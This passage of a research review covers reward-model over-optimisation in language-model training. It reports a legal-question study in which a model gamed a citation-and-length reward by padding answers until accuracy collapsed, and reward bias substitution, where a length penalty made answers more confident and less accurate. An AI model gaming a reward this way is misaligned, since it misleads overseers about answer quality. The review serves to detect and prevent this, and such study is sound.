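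| Rubric | Accuracy, strong pairs | Accuracy, weak pairs | Win rate, general | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt only | 40.3% | 66.2% | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Four great, diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

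Accuracy on strong pairs is below 50% because ties count as errors. The most informative comparison is between one good pair and one great pair. The good pair gave slightly higher accuracy on weak answers, but the great pair gave higher accuracy on strong answers and led to better training in all three areas. This fits Zhang and colleagues' theory that errors among the best answers matter most.

The last two rows fit it less well, because adding diversity improved training while accuracy on strong pairs fell slightly. With about 1,000 pairs in each test, a difference of 1.3 points could be noise. GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics, supplied the preferences and judged the trained models. Zhang and colleagues used one model for all three to rule out a mismatch between standards, but this makes agreement between the offline test and the training result more likely. Scores also broadly rose on two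 benchmarks with expert-written criteria, one in health and one in finance.

In longer training runs, models trained on the prompt-only rubrics or on rubrics refined with a single pair peaked early and then got rapidly worse. Models trained on the diverse rubrics also declined, but much later. An offline comparison could rank these rubrics fairly well, but it couldn't show how long a developer could safely keep training on any of them.

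### A reward that rose while accuracy fell

A small study of legal questions shows that a model's reward can rise while the true quality of its answers falls sharply. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B on a formula that rewarded citations, legal jargon and length. The average reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7 during training, while accuracy on 320 yes-or-no questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%.

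Nearly all of the fall came from missing answers. The instructions required the model to finish with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", and the share of responses that did so dropped from 90.0% to 10.9%. Responses were limited to 256 tokens, but the formula's score kept rising with length beyond that limit. The model's responses grew to the limit, and many were probably cut off before the answer line. When the model did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, but on only about 35 questions. Sahoo and Shenk accept that a higher limit might have prevented much of the fall.

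This is weak evidence against offline tests, because a sensible test would have rejected the formula straight away. The formula did not measure correctness, and even before training, responses with more of these surface features were slightly less likely to be right. The formula also wasn't an LLM judge, which might well have detected that the answer was missing. The study used one model, one set of weights and one training run.

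The early measurements are more useful. On a separate set of 84 questions, accuracy fell from 50.0% at step 15 to 44.0% at step 30 and 33.3% at step 45 of 476. Someone checking a few dozen answers in the first tenth of training could have stopped the run. The study also included a warning score built from the same surface features as the reward. After training, it was close to its maximum for almost every response, so it could no longer separate right answers from wrong ones.

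### Correcting one bias can worsen another

Developers often respond to a known bias by correcting the judge and then testing the corrected version offline. Lamparth and colleagues argue that this can miss a new problem. In Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, the main experiment subtracted a length penalty from a reward model's score:

corrected score = original score − λ × (number of tokens)/100.

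The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with λ set to 0, 4 and 8, and repeated each setting four times. As λ rose from 0 to 8, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. The model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the changes in both.

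Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, where a correction makes one feature less rewarding and training shifts towards another that the reward model also overrates. Reward models often score hedged answers lower, so training could plausibly shift towards shorter and more confident answers. But the rise in confidence is small compared with the 15-point fall in accuracy. Leaving out useful working or detail might explain the fall better, in which case the penalty was too blunt.

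They also prove that offline scores can't show whether a correction will work. They construct four cases with the same reward model, the same correction and the same test answers, so every offline score is identical, even if the true quality of every test answer is known. Only the model about to be trained differs. In one case the correction works, in another it works but worsens a second bias, in a third it worsens the second bias without improving quality, and in the last it lowers quality.

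Suppose one model's short answers are as cautious as its long ones, while another model shortens its answers by dropping caveats. The same length penalty will make the second model sound more confident, but not the first. A developer can't tell from test answers taken from other sources which of these models they have. The theorem shows that this can happen but doesn't establish how often it does.

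Published corrections have shown similar problems under best-of-N. Lamparth and colleagues applied a correction that adjusts scores for length to five reward models. It cut the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04 when all answers were pooled. Among answers to the same prompt, however, four of the five corrected models tended to give shorter answers higher scores, and in three of those four the new correlation was stronger than the original. With one reward model, best-of-N accuracy on school mathematics fell by 3.6 points. The correction by Fein and colleagues, which removes a direction from the reward model's activations, did better and still improved true quality for four of the five models.

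### What a predictive test would need

To predict what happens in training, a test has to include answers from the model being optimised. Best-of-N with a large N takes the least compute, and shows which of the answers the model already gives the judge scores highest. A short training run covers more, because it can make rare answers common. Lamparth and colleagues recommend running either test with at least two starting models from different families, and recording changes in confidence and flattery as well as length.

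The answers with the highest scores then need fresh labels. A developer could take several hundred prompts, draw a few answers to each from the partly trained model, and have experts or an objective check label the highest-scoring answer for each prompt. The experts shouldn't see the judge's scores. Labelling some randomly chosen answers as well would show whether the highest-scoring answers are still better than the rest. The labels must come from a source that doesn't share the judge's weaknesses, or they may fail in the same way as the legal study's warning score.

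Each new version of a judge also has to be tested on new labels, because testing it on the labels used to improve it will overstate how good it is. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports that developers adjusted a judge's prompt until it matched human labels on 80% of a small sample from 15 code directories. On the full set of 54 repositories, the same prompt matched only 51.9%.

One test at the start can't show when a decline will begin, so the developer has to repeat it during training. The warning sign is that the judge's average score keeps rising while the share of good answers among those it scores highest falls. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70% correct, a developer needs about 290 labelled answers for each of the two tests being compared. Labelling them costs little compared with a large training run, though detecting smaller declines takes many more labels.

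The new labels can also improve the judge for the next round, as long as the developer keeps some back for testing. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated this cycle, retraining the reward model between rounds of training. Over-optimisation shrank from one round to the next but never disappeared, and the gains began to level off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the original language model was the most reliable approach, although it left less room for improvement.
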